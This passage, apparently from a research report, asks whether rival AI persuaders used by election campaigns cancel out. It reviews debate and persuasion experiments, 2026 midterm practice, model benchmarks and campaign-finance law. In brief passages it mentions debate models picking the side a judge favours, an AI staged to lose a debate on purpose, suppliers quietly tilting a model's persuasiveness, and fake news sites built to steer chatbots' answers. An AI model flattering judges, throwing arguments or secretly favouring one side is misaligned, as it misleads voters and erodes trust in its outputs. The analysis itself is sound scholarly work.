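Elections would also lack some of the conditions that made debate work. The two debaters answered each other in a transcript of about 600 words, but campaigns can't answer each other when they talk to voters in private. The AI that out-persuaded elite debaters wrote nearly 300 words in a single message, so a voter could easily read ten times the length of that transcript from two campaigns without seeing either side's claims next to the other's reply.

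Carro and colleagues paid their judges to be attentive. They recruited about 690 people and kept the answers of 507, excluding, among others, those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, whereas an election also counts the votes of inattentive people. On the other hand, the judges were not allowed to look anything up, while a voter who doubts both campaigns can look for another source.

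Above all, every judge in a debate heard both sides. Suppose that 62% of voters start with the right answer to a factual question, and that each campaign reaches half of them at random. If each group responds as Rahman's judges did, and two separate conversations work as well as a debate, the result is as follows:

| What voters hear | Share of voters | Share with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
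| Both campaigns | 25% | 70% |
| Only the campaign that is right | 25% | 84% |
| Only the campaign that is wrong | 25% | 37% |
| Neither campaign | 25% | 62% |

Overall, about 63% of voters would have the right answer, only one percentage point more than if there had been no campaign. If everyone heard both sides, 70% would. Equally skilled campaigns with equal reach would therefore do little to help voters reach the right answer unless the same voters heard both.

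Party loyalty could weaken the effect further. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT discuss an economic misconception with 2,144 Americans who held it. A short message saying that the AI was biased against their party made the conversation 28% less effective at correcting the misconception. Encouragingly, most of the effect remained, so even suspicious voters can learn something from a true claim. But a campaign's AI really is working against the other party, so the voters who most need its corrections may be especially reluctant to accept them.

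### Questions without a right answer

Many election issues are partly about values, but most debate experiments use only questions with a right answer. Carro and colleagues say they avoided politically divisive subjects partly because these often have no objective answer. Researchers could still measure whether a debate changed people's opinions, but a change wouldn't necessarily mean people were judging better.

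An earlier paper from the same group, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), did use such questions, to test whether AI argues better for positions it appears to believe. The researchers put 300 moral dilemmas and other contentious questions to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each question several times and in different words, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. They treated those answers as the models' beliefs, then had the models debate each other in front of a weaker AI judge.

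The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they appeared to believe. This fits the idea that lying convincingly is hard, but a model's belief about a moral dilemma is not a fact that voters should learn. If the leading models all favoured Brandt's view of public transport, two campaigns renting the same model might not have equally skilled persuaders, and the difference would not depend on which policy was better.

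It is unclear how far this result applies to voters, because no humans judged the debates. In contrast to this result, another AI that compared pairs of arguments by the same model gave higher ratings to those that went against the model's apparent beliefs, especially for clarity and relevance. When a model could choose a side, it usually chose the one the judge seemed likely to favour over the one that matched its own answers, as a campaign trying to win votes might.

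When the debaters took turns, the judge also tended to favour the one that spoke second, since it could answer the other's latest argument and its own last argument went unanswered. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, by contrast, the first speaker has the advantage.

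## Whether opposing influences cancel out among voters

Suppose that Adler's AI moves voters towards him exactly as much as Brandt's AI moves them towards her. A defender of balanced competition may say that the two effects cancel out, leaving the election as it would have been without either system. This could happen in two ways. If every voter hears both systems, each may move 12 points one way and 12 points back. If half the voters hear only Adler's system and half hear only Brandt's, nobody moves back, but the votes Adler gains may equal the votes he loses.

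The vote totals look the same whether opposing influences cancel within each voter or only across the electorate. Suppose each point near the middle of the scale from 0 (Brandt) to 100 (Adler) holds 1% of voters, and each system talks to a random half of them. About 12% of voters start less than 12 points below the dividing line, and the half who hear Adler's system switch to him. Another 12% start less than 12 points above it, and the half who hear Brandt's system switch to her. The totals don't change, but 12% of the electorate has voted differently because of the persuaders. Only cancellation within each voter could leave those votes unchanged, and even that might not undo the wrong, as Joyce's two conversations suggest.

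### What happens when people hear two human messages

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argues that a message changes someone's opinion only if that person both receives and accepts it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they are better at noticing and rejecting those that conflict with their loyalties. When most messages favor the same position, attentive people on both sides tend to adopt it. When the messages are balanced, attentive people mostly accept the ones from their own side, so the two sides' opinions move apart.

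Zaller's best-known example is American opinion on the Vietnam War. In the mid-1960s, when leaders of both parties mostly backed the war, attentive liberals and conservatives were both more likely to support it than people who paid little attention to politics. By 1970 the leaders had split, and attentive liberals had become much less supportive while attentive conservatives had not. Two opposed AI persuaders could have a similar effect if voters listened mainly to the one they already agreed with. Average opinion might hardly move, but each side's supporters would become more committed. Zaller relied on surveys, so other events of the war years may explain part of the pattern.

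Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault tested balanced messages experimentally in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004). They studied frames, which present an issue in a way that draws attention to one consideration. About 85% of people said an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally when the question mentioned the importance of free speech, compared with about 45% when it mentioned the risk of violence. People who heard both considerations gave answers that followed their own values more closely. Those who cared most about freedom tended to allow the rally, and those who cared most about order tended to oppose it.

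This is probably the most encouraging result for balanced competition. Returning to their values may even be better for people than returning to their first answer, which could depend on what they happened to think of. But the experiment presented two single-phrase frames together, both appealing to values that most people already held, and an election campaign doesn't guarantee any of these conditions.

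In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested whether opposing arguments cancel out when one is stronger than the other. They had people rate how persuasive various arguments were, then gave other participants different combinations of them. One experiment concerned a plan to limit urban growth. One strong argument for the plan was that it would preserve open space, and one against it was that it would raise housing costs. Two strong arguments on opposite sides roughly cancelled out, but a strong argument beat a weak one, even when the weak one was repeated. A weak reply sometimes backfired and pushed people further towards the strong argument.

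Chong and Druckman measured an argument's strength by how persuasive people found it, not by whether it was sound. A superhuman persuader might therefore make a poor case as strong as a good one, and the two would cancel out when they shouldn't. If AI could find strong arguments for only one side, the other side's AI could hurt its own candidate by replying.

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman varied the time between opposing messages. The messages neutralised each other when people received them together. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought carefully about each message as it arrived held on to their first opinion and gave more weight to the earlier one. So the same two messages can favour either side, depending on their order and on how the listener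 thinks.

Most of these messages were a sentence or a short article. People can forget a sentence in three weeks, but the effects of a conversation with an AI that answers their own objections might last longer, or the conversation might leave them better prepared to resist the next attempt to persuade them.

### One AI for each candidate

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI arguing for opposing candidates. The experiments took place before the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election and the 2025 Polish presidential election. Participants rated their preference between the two main candidates from 0 to 100, named the issue that mattered most to them, and explained their views on it. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for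 one of the candidates, and rated their preference again. The researchers chose the candidate at random, so some participants heard arguments for the candidate they already supported.

Conversations in the US experiment covered either a policy or a personal quality such as integrity. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that in the policy conversations, the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters only 1.51 points towards Trump, though some press reports give 2.3 points. In Canada and Poland, the AI moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

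The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares people who talked to one candidate's AI with people who talked to the rival's.

| Election | Gap in preference (points) | Extra votes for the more left-leaning candidate (percentage points) | Extra votes for the more right-leaning candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 | 3.1 (Harris) | 2.2 (Trump) |
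| Canada | 10.0 | 8.4 (Carney) | 9.8 (Poilievre) |
| Poland, first round | 9.9 | 9.5 (Trzaskowski) | 6.3 (Nawrocki) |
| Poland, runoff | not asked separately | 11.4 (Trzaskowski) | 13.3 (Nawrocki) |

The experiments in Canada and Poland came close to the balance that defenders of open competition hope for. Compared with people's ratings before the conversation, the pro-Carney AI moved Canadians 4.6 points towards Carney and the pro-Poilievre AI moved them 5.2 points towards Poilievre. In Poland, each AI moved people 5.2 points towards its candidate. If the two AIs in either country had each talked to a random half of the voters, their effects on average opinion would have nearly cancelled out. But the effects would have cancelled only in the average, because each participant heard one side and was not moved back by the other.

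The American results look less balanced, but it is hard to be sure how much less. The experiment had no control group that talked to an AI about something unrelated, so random assignment shows only the difference in ratings between people who talked to one AI and people who talked to the other. To estimate each AI's effect separately, the researchers had to compare people's ratings before and after the conversation. If everyone had moved 1.2 points towards Harris during the study for some other reason, each AI's true effect on voters who opposed its candidate would have been about 2.7 points.

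Comparing the two AIs' listeners with each other avoids this problem, because general drift would have affected both groups equally. Lin and colleagues' estimates imply that the choice of AI made a difference of about 3.7 points among strong Trump supporters and 2.1 points among strong Harris supporters. The imbalance is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

### Why the same technology can have unequal effects

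The clearest imbalance comes from a smaller experiment in the same study, about a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. This one did have a control group, for people with strong views. Among 99 strong opponents, an AI arguing for the measure raised support by 14.8 points. Among 209 strong supporters, an AI arguing against it lowered support by 5.6 points. Both AIs had the same design and made about equally accurate claims. The supporters may have had firmer opinions, perhaps because of personal experience, or the arguments for the measure may have been better than those against it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and with so few participants the true difference could be much smaller.

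Voters also differ in how much they trust AI. In Canada, trust in AI was the best predictor of how much the conversation moved someone. In Poland, the best predictor was age, and older people moved less. These analyses were exploratory and need confirmation. But if Brandt's supporters trusted AI less than Adler's did, two identical systems would take more votes from Adler than from Brandt.

Participants had a reason to trust the AI that real voters wouldn't have. Lin and colleagues told them beforehand that it was neutral and non-judgemental, and explained only afterwards that it had been trying to persuade them. A campaign could hardly describe its own AI that way. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning about partisan bias made an AI less persuasive, so the effects in a real election might be smaller for both candidates. The effects would also be unequal if one party's supporters were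 quicker to suspect bias.

A law that limited what both campaigns' AIs could say might hurt one campaign more than the other, depending on which arguments each relied on. In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some versions of the AI to avoid facts and evidence. With those versions, the gap between the two AIs' listeners was 4.2 points instead of 10.0 in Canada, and 2.2 points instead of 9.9 in Poland. In Canada, both candidates' AIs lost about half their effect. In Poland, the pro-Trzaskowski AI still moved people by 1.9 points, but the pro-Nawrocki AI had no clear effect overall, and it moved Nawrocki's own supporters 3.3 points towards his rival.

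### Unequal accuracy

In all three countries, the AI that argued for the more right-leaning candidate made less accurate claims. Another AI rated the accuracy of each message from 0 to 100. In the United States, the pro-Trump AI's average rating was 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris AI's. This gap was widest at the start of a conversation, at about 35 points, and had fallen below 9 by the end. The average gap was about 5 points in Canada and 6 in Poland. Lin and colleagues also asked 12 other models to write opening messages for the same people, and the pro-Trump messages were again less accurate.

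These ratings should be treated with some care, because the AI fact-checker sometimes penalised opinion as well as error. It gave 0 out of 100 to a paragraph praising Trump's integrity and to one praising Harris's transparency, partly because it found both of them biased. In the referee reports that *Nature* published as *Persuading Voters Using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), one referee asked whether anyone could fact-check a claim such as "Trump managed the pandemic well". On a set of news articles, however, the AI fact-checker agreed with professional fact-checkers more closely than they agreed with each other. When the researchers showed 80 of its ratings of campaign messages to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, the combined group agreed with all of them on average.

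The pro-Trump AI made less accurate claims and persuaded fewer opponents, which fits the truth argument, but the other experiments don't support the conclusion that inaccuracy made it less persuasive. In Poland the two AIs differed in accuracy but were equally persuasive, and in Massachusetts they were equally accurate but differed in persuasiveness. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the study, suggests instead that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models "know".

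A difference in accuracy between two AI systems is a problem even when their influences on a voter cancel out. If one system gives a voter ten true claims and the other gives her six true claims and four false ones, her support for a candidate may end up where it started. She would still have four new false beliefs, which could affect how she later judges the winner's record.

### Whether both effects last equally long

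Opposing effects that cancel on the day of the conversations may not cancel on polling day if one fades faster. Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later, and 84% responded. Those who responded kept about a third of the change in preference measured straight after the conversation. If everyone who didn't respond had lost all of it, the figure for all participants would be about a quarter.

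That estimate comes from testing whether the people who changed most on the day still differed most from their original rating. A more direct test compares people who had talked to the pro-Harris AI with people who had talked to the pro-Trump AI. The remaining difference between the groups was about 0.75 points, which was 26% of its original size and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers say that the direct test has too little statistical power. In their simulations, it detected a lasting effect only 41% of the time, compared with 85% for their own method. Both methods give similar estimates, so some of the effect probably lasted, but the experiment was too small to show whether the two AIs' effects on preference faded at the same rate.

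The answers about voting slightly suggest that opposing influences may not cancel out. A month later, people who had talked to the pro-Harris AI were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to plan to vote for Harris than people who had talked to the pro-Trump AI, but the two groups were equally likely to plan to vote for Trump. This is weak evidence, because the researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance and the Harris result was only just statistically significant.

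### Equal effects and a different winner

Two persuaders who move opinions by the same amount for the same length of time may still win different numbers of votes, because the outcome also depends on how close each side's persuadable voters are to switching. A *Nature* referee reviewing *Persuading Voters Using Human-AI Dialogues* made a related point, asking how many people had crossed 50, since someone who moves from 100 to 98 has changed very little.

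Suppose 100,000 people vote in the mayoral election, and without any persuaders Adler would win by 52,000 votes to 48,000. On each side, 20,000 voters are open to persuasion and the rest have made up their minds. Adler's persuadable voters are spread evenly between 50 and 70 on the scale. Brandt's are spread evenly between 25 and 45, so they are 5 points further from the dividing line. Each system talks only to the other candidate's persuadable voters and moves all of them by the same number of points.

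| Points moved by each system | Voters who switch to Brandt | Voters who switch to Adler | Adler's final vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 52,000 | Adler |
| 5 | 5,000 | 0 | 47,000 | Brandt |
| 10 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 47,000 | Brandt |
| 20 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 47,000 | Brandt |
| 25 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 52,000 | Adler |

This competition is balanced in skill, reach and rules. Every push towards Adler is matched by an equal push towards Brandt, so the average opinion in the city never changes. Yet Brandt wins in three of the four cases with persuaders. If all 40,000 persuadable voters had heard both systems and the effects had simply added up, each would have ended up with their original opinion and Adler would have won.

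Adler also wins when each system moves people by 25 points, and by the same margin as if there had been no campaign. The margin doesn't show that all 40,000 persuadable voters have changed sides. It has returned to its original size because both systems are now strong enough to move every voter who was open to persuasion.

Brandt's supporters could say that she won fairly when the effects were smaller, because Adler's lead depended on people who only slightly preferred him, and campaigns exist to persuade such people. That is a good reply if her system gave them accurate reasons, but it shows only that balanced competition can be fair to both candidates, not that it preserves the result voters would otherwise have chosen.

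The Polish experiment illustrates how the way opinions turn into votes can vary within a single election. Each candidate gained more votes among people who talked to his own AI than among people who talked to his opponent's. When people considered the first round, which had many candidates, this gap was larger for Trzaskowski than for Nawrocki. When the same people considered a runoff between the two men, it was larger for Nawrocki. The margins of error are wide enough that both differences could be due to chance. But people who favour a minor candidate in the first round have to choose someone else in a runoff, so the number of voters each side could win over can change between rounds.

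Turnout creates another imbalance. In the US experiment, each candidate's AI made that candidate's supporters about 2 points more likely to vote, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the rival's AI did. The difference was 4 to 5 points among people who weren't already certain to vote, and less than 1 point among those who were. If 15,000 of Adler's supporters and 5,000 of Brandt's were unsure about voting, equally good systems would bring out about three times as many extra voters for Adler as for Brandt.

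### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published experiment in which each participant talked to two AI persuaders on opposing sides while researchers varied the order and amount of persuasion. In AI debates, two systems argue before one judge, but mostly on factual questions and in a single shared transcript.

Two studies come fairly close to testing this. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people discussed a social issue with a chatbot before discussing it with another person. One version of the chatbot always disagreed, one always agreed, and one gave arguments for both sides. The chatbot that disagreed changed opinions the most, though people trusted it less. But each participant talked to only one chatbot, and the balanced version didn't argue for one side over the other. A single source that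 presents both sides may have quite different effects from two rivals that each try to defeat the other.

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment in Japan that put two AIs in the same conversation. One encouraged the participant to do something, and the other, called Yuu, replied with counter-arguments. As the title indicates, the experiment tested whether people conform when they see another AI give in. Because Yuu could lose on purpose, the experiment doesn't show what happens when both sides try to win. But it suggests that real campaigns could stage a debate against a weak opponent and present it as balanced.

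An experiment that tested cancellation properly could work as follows:

1. Researchers measure each person's preference between two candidates, their voting intention and their knowledge of the relevant facts.
2. Each person has two conversations. In each one, the AI argues for Adler, argues for Brandt or discusses something non-political. This gives nine possible sequences, which the researchers assign at random.
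3. Some people have both conversations on the same day, and others wait two weeks between them.
4. Each AI sends either three messages or ten, so that the two sides' doses are sometimes equal and sometimes not.
5. Researchers repeat the measurements after each conversation and again a month later.

If the effects add up, people who hear both sides should end with the same opinions as people who had two non-political conversations, whichever side came first. If Chong and Druckman's findings apply to AI, people should instead lean towards the second persuader, especially after a two-week wait. The sequences in which the same side speaks twice would show how much a second conversation adds. Unequal doses would show how quickly opinion shifts towards one side as its advantage in effort grows.

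The experiment would have to be large. In the Canadian data, people who had started with the same preference and talked to the same AI still differed afterwards, with a standard deviation of about 18 points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point imbalance. Nine groups would require more than 11,000 people, and testing different timings or doses would require more. That would be expensive but possible, since Hackenburg and colleagues have recruited far more people.

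An average change of zero would not show that the influences had cancelled within each voter, because half of the people who heard both sides might have moved up by 8 points and half down by 8. The influences would then have cancelled only in the count. Researchers can't observe what the same person would have thought without the conversations, but they can compare the spread of opinions in each group. Shifts of this size would raise the standard deviation from about 18 points to between 19 and 20, and groups of 1,250 should be large enough to detect the difference. The knowledge questions would help distinguish people like Martin, who learned something from both sides, from people like Joyce, who only became more afraid.

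Paid participants usually finish both conversations because they want the money, whereas voters can stop after one. Experiments should therefore let some participants skip the second conversation without losing pay. If the people most moved by the first persuader were also the most likely to refuse the second, opposing influences could cancel out among people who heard both but not among voters.

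## Whether the two sides can be kept equal, and by what rules

Even if equal persuasion cancelled out perfectly, someone would have to keep the two sides equal. In the 2026 US midterms, campaigns used AI persuaders with almost no rules requiring balance.

### What campaigns did in the 2026 midterms

Some candidates hired firms whose AI texts with voters. According to CBS News, the campaign supplies its speeches, press releases and website, and the AI discusses only that material. It texts a voter, who can reply, ignore it or opt out. The system at one firm, Convos.ai, scores each person from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign), so the campaign knows whom to contact again. Campaigns can also read the full conversations. Most states don't require campaigns to tell voters they are texting with an AI.

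Very few people reply to campaigns' texts. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 for every 100 texts. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and had about 400 conversations. Vector says that 10% to 20% of the people who reply keep talking for at least an hour, compared with a typical 14 minutes in the experiments on expert persuaders. If 20 conversations win one vote, as the 2025 study of chatbot costs assumed, Vector's AI won about 1,750 votes across all its clients' elections.

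Vector trained its AI in deep canvassing, a method based on sympathetic listening. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, AIs told to use this method were less persuasive than AIs simply told to persuade. Deep canvassing may still suit a campaign, which has to keep people in the conversation without paying them. But participants in the experiments stayed longer than they had to, averaging seven exchanges when two were enough to earn the fee.

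Hindustan Times reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Michigan, paid $170,000 to Daisychain, another company whose AI texts voters. After the vote, NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reported an estimate from researchers who track political advertising that at least $187 million went to advertisements made with AI, with more than 90% of it supporting Republicans. Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas remade the "Daisy" advertisement, with a young girl on a hospital bed, to attack his opponent over medical treatment for transgender children.

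Paxton lost, as did many of the other Republicans AI advertisements supported, and strategists told NHPR that the advertisements hadn't been pivotal. The strategists were giving an impression that they hadn't measured, and the candidates might have lost by more without the advertisements. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how AI texting affected the vote either.

The two parties may also have favoured different tools. The candidates these reports name as texting with AI were Democrats, while Republicans bought most of the AI advertisements. A few news reports are poor evidence of how common texting was in either party, but they suggest equal spending on AI wouldn't have meant equal persuasion.

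### How campaigns try to influence voters' own chatbots

Campaigns also try to reach voters through the AI assistants that voters already use. Hindustan Times cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants in which at least 38% of voters had learned something about the election from an AI search summary. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes CampSight, a system that a left-leaning organisation built to show candidates what chatbots say about them. A candidate for a Denver-area transit board found that chatbots didn't recognise the office he was running for. He arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election reference site, so that the site would list the race.

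That probably helped voters whichever candidate they preferred, but other methods don't. The cybersecurity firm VisionHeight found dozens of apparently AI-generated websites that posed as local newspapers to get chatbots to describe certain congressional candidates favourably. A voter who gets a text from Adler's campaign knows to be suspicious of it. If her own assistant repeats the same claim from a fake newspaper, she has less reason to doubt it, and Brandt's campaign may never learn that she heard it.

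Candidates with less material online can also be at a disadvantage when nobody is cheating. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* quotes a West Virginian's conversation about his Senate race. ChatGPT summarised Senator Shelley Moore Capito's record on immigration. It found less detail about her challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and wrote that it had avoided attributing standard Democratic positions to her without evidence. This was honest, but it left the voter with much more information about the incumbent than about her challenger.

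### Unequal data

AI conversations can give a campaign information about voters as well as win their votes. Campaigns use the bots to learn what each voter wants and to shape later messages, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). One Republican strategist expects consultants to use data from 2026 to target individuals in the next election.

Records of past conversations may be more valuable for training a campaign's AI than for targeting voters. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, training open models on past conversations increased their persuasiveness much more than giving them personal information about the listener did. The researchers had 56,283 conversations to train on, and Vector alone has more than 35,000, all from working for one party. But the researchers had asked people for their opinions before and after each conversation.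 A campaign mostly has its own AI's guess about whether a voter changed her mind, which is much weaker training data.

The scores could also save money. A campaign that knows who replied last time can stop texting people who never reply, so it pays less per conversation than a new rival does. That advantage grows with every election, even if both sides use the same AI.

### Differences between suppliers' models

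Two campaigns with equal budgets may still rent models that differ in persuasiveness. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models built and controlled by four companies. In the second of two experiments, in November 2025, 6,157 people gave their view on a $15 minimum wage or on lower college fees for undocumented immigrants. Most then talked to an AI that argued against their view, and the rest formed a placebo group. The table shows how many percentage points each model shifted the share of people supporting the policy in the direction it argued for.

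| Model | Average effect | Told only to persuade | Told to persuade with information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The averages have wide margins of error because results varied by issue and by the side argued. On the minimum wage alone, where the estimates were more precise, Claude's effect was 16.7 points and Grok's was 10.7. Claude also ranked first and Grok last overall in an earlier experiment with some different models. Suppliers have since released newer models, so the order may have changed, although Hackenburg and colleagues also found a Claude model the most persuasive in 2026.

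Claude's average effect was 58% larger than Grok's. If the same ratio held on the scale used for Ruth, the voter who started 10 points from the dividing line, the effect on her vote would depend on how far the weaker system moved her. If it moved her 12 points, the stronger system would need an 83% edge to flip her, so her vote wouldn't change. If it moved her 40 points, a 25% edge would be enough, so her vote would change.

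Giving both campaigns the same model wouldn't make them equally skilled. GPT-5 did 9.4 points better when simply told to persuade than when told to rely on information, a larger gap than the one between Claude and Grok. Claude and Grok did better when told to rely on information. A campaign therefore has to test which instructions suit its model, and one with more money can run more tests.

### What a supplier can decide

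Hackenburg and colleagues argue that superhuman persuasion could concentrate power in two ways. If only some campaigns can get the best AI, those campaigns gain power. If both sides can get it, the suppliers gain power, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. Even perfectly equal access for campaigns would not solve this second problem.

A supplier could give one campaign an advantage while serving both. It could forbid its models to criticise candidates' competence, which sounds fair but would hurt Brandt more if her best argument is that Adler has miscounted the cost of his fare cut. Its model could also be slightly worse at arguing for one side. Suppose both campaigns use the model to reach every voter, and it moves people 12.9 points when arguing for Brandt but 10% less when arguing for Adler. Average opinion would shift about 1.3 points towards Brandt, as much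 as if Adler's system had reached 10% fewer voters.

A tilt of this size would be hard to notice, unlike an outright refusal. If opinions varied as much as in the Canadian experiment, researchers would need about 3,000 people talking to each side's AI to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even a clear difference wouldn't show that the supplier had caused it, because one candidate may have better arguments.

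So far, suppliers seem to have let their models argue either side. Chen and colleagues report no refusals in their first experiment and one in their second, when Claude discussed both sides instead of persuading. Competition also limits how much a supplier can favor one side. If a supplier weakened its model for Adler by more than the model's lead over the next best, Adler could do better by switching. This protection fails when one model is far ahead of the others, or when all the suppliers want the same result, as they might in an election about regulating or taxing AI.

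Suppliers can influence voters without any campaign's involvement, through the assistants that people consult. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) reports preliminary results from a Princeton team that audited ChatGPT in five states with close Senate races. The team had 160 people ask ChatGPT about the election from their own accounts before the vote, and 167 people do so about a week afterwards. When people named a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked whom to vote for, ChatGPT picked a candidate in 2 of 576 answers before the election. When people asked afterwards whom they should have voted for, it picked a candidate in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat.

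The sources changed too. Before the vote, 78% of the answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a non-profit whose information OpenAI had built into ChatGPT for the election, but afterwards none did. The researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT responded to the end of the election or to the past tense of the questions. Either way, a supplier could remove ChatGPT's pre-election restraint for every user at once, and no campaign can reach so many people so quickly.

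Suppliers also have a commercial reason to stay neutral, since they can sell to both campaigns, but this means they have no interest in getting the campaigns to spend less. Schneier and Sanders argue in *Is AI Good for Democracy?* that AI companies profit from the race whichever side leads, and they recommend antitrust regulation and public alternatives to the companies' AI.

### Limits on spending and public money

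The most direct remedy for unequal reach is to limit what campaigns can spend, as Britain does. At the 2024 general election, a party contesting every seat in Great Britain could spend about £34 million on its national campaign, with separate limits for individual candidates and outside groups. Such a limit caps the richest party's spending, but a party that can raise only £5 million can still be outspent nearly seven to one.

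Cheap AI weakens spending limits because the same money buys much more persuasion. At 10 pence per conversation, £34 million would pay for 340 million conversations, about seven for every registered voter. A limit on the number of AI conversations would address this more directly, and officials could check compliance against suppliers' records. Politicians could abuse either kind of limit by setting it low, which favours incumbents, whom voters already know, over challengers.

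American courts would not allow the British system. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld limits on donations to candidates but struck down limits on campaigns' own spending. It rejected the idea that the government may restrict some people's speech to make other people's relatively louder. In June 2026, the Court went further in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, striking down by six votes to three the limits on what parties spend in coordination with their candidates. Those limits had ranged from $65,300 for some House races to about $4.1 million for the largest Senate ones. The Court said that only preventing corruption, or the appearance of it, can justify limits on campaign money, and that corruption here means exchanging money for political favours, so keeping two campaigns equal is not a permissible aim.

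A national party can now spend without limit on its candidate's AI persuader, even if the party and candidate plan together what the persuader will say. Disclosure laws and limits on donations to candidates remain, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Invalidates Limits On Political Party Coordinated Expenditures*, and the Court didn't decide whether super PACs may coordinate with candidates in the same way.

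When the Supreme Court struck down limits on coordinated campaign spending, both sides of the Court claimed to be protecting fair elections. *Supreme Court Strikes Down Campaign Finance Limits* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that parties could now "compete equally under the same rules", while Justice Elena Kagan warned in dissent that the law was becoming less able to stop corruption and so to preserve "democratic legitimacy". Equal rules still allow one side to reach ten times as many voters as the other, and party leaders seem to have understood this. *Supreme Court strikes down coordinated campaign spending limits* (CBS News) reports that Republicans praised the ruling for levelling the playing field, while Democrats, whose committees had defended the limits in court, called it a win for billionaire donors.

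Public funding, which *Buckley* allowed, can raise the poorer campaign's spending without restricting the richer one's. But a fixed grant doesn't guarantee balance. If Brandt gets £100,000 and Adler raises £200,000, Adler has a 67% chance of winning in the contest model at *r* = 1 and 89% at *r* = 3. Arizona tried to solve this by giving publicly funded candidates more money when privately funded opponents or outside groups outspent them. In *Arizona Free Enterprise Club v. Bennett* (2011), the Supreme Court struck that down too, because a privately funded candidate who spent more would trigger payments to an opponent. American governments can therefore give campaigns a minimum amount, but can't make it rise with the opponent's spending. The officials who decide which candidates qualify could also use public funding to keep new parties out.

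### Equal airtime and equal access to models

Broadcasting offers a precedent for equalising reach directly. Britain bans paid political advertising on television and radio and gives parties free broadcasts instead. American stations that give or sell time to one candidate must generally offer rivals the same opportunity, except in news coverage. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made broadcasters give people time to reply to attacks, reasoning that broadcast frequencies were scarce.

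Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. The Court discussed at length the concern that a few companies controlled the press, but still held that the government couldn't dictate what editors published.

An AI persuader seems closer to the newspaper, because there is no shortage of frequencies for text messages and anyone can set up a chatbot. A defender of equal time could answer that very few companies can build the best models, and that this scarcity now matters more than the scarcity of radio frequencies. Courts would probably be reluctant to accept that argument after *Tornillo*, especially since the Supreme Court relied on the case again in 2024 when it treated social media platforms' selection of posts as protected expression. Equal time would also do little for nearly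 all voters, because they don't reply.

A rule requiring suppliers to offer every campaign the same model, at the same price and with the same restrictions, would address unequal skill. On the benchmark's figures, it could remove a gap of about 7 points between the best and worst models, but not the 9-point gap between good and bad instructions for GPT-5. A supplier could narrow the second gap by publishing the instructions that work best, though this would also make both campaigns more persuasive. Courts might uphold the rule if it only required suppliers to serve all candidates alike. A rule that forced a company's model to argue for a candidate the company objected to would be more like the Florida law.

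Equal access wouldn't remove the supplier's own power, which is the reason for considering a public model. But government control of that model would give the same power to people who are often candidates themselves. An independent body could run it instead, with both parties entitled to test it. No one would use it unless it were nearly as persuasive as the commercial models.

### Both sides in one conversation

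Equalising rules don't help a voter who hears only one campaign. If Adler's AI texted Ruth, a law could require the message to link to a shared conversation in which Brandt's AI would answer. Each system might get three turns of 100 words, as in Carro and colleagues' debates. Ruth would see the auditor's figures beside Adler's claim about the fare cut, and neither campaign could tell her anything without its opponent knowing.

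This rule has more direct support than the others from experiments on whether people reach correct answers. Judges in the COVID-19 debates were right 70% of the time, compared with 60% after hearing one adviser. Chong and Druckman found that opposing messages cancel out better when people receive them together. But nobody has shown that a shared conversation leads people to better votes, as opposed to better answers to factual questions.

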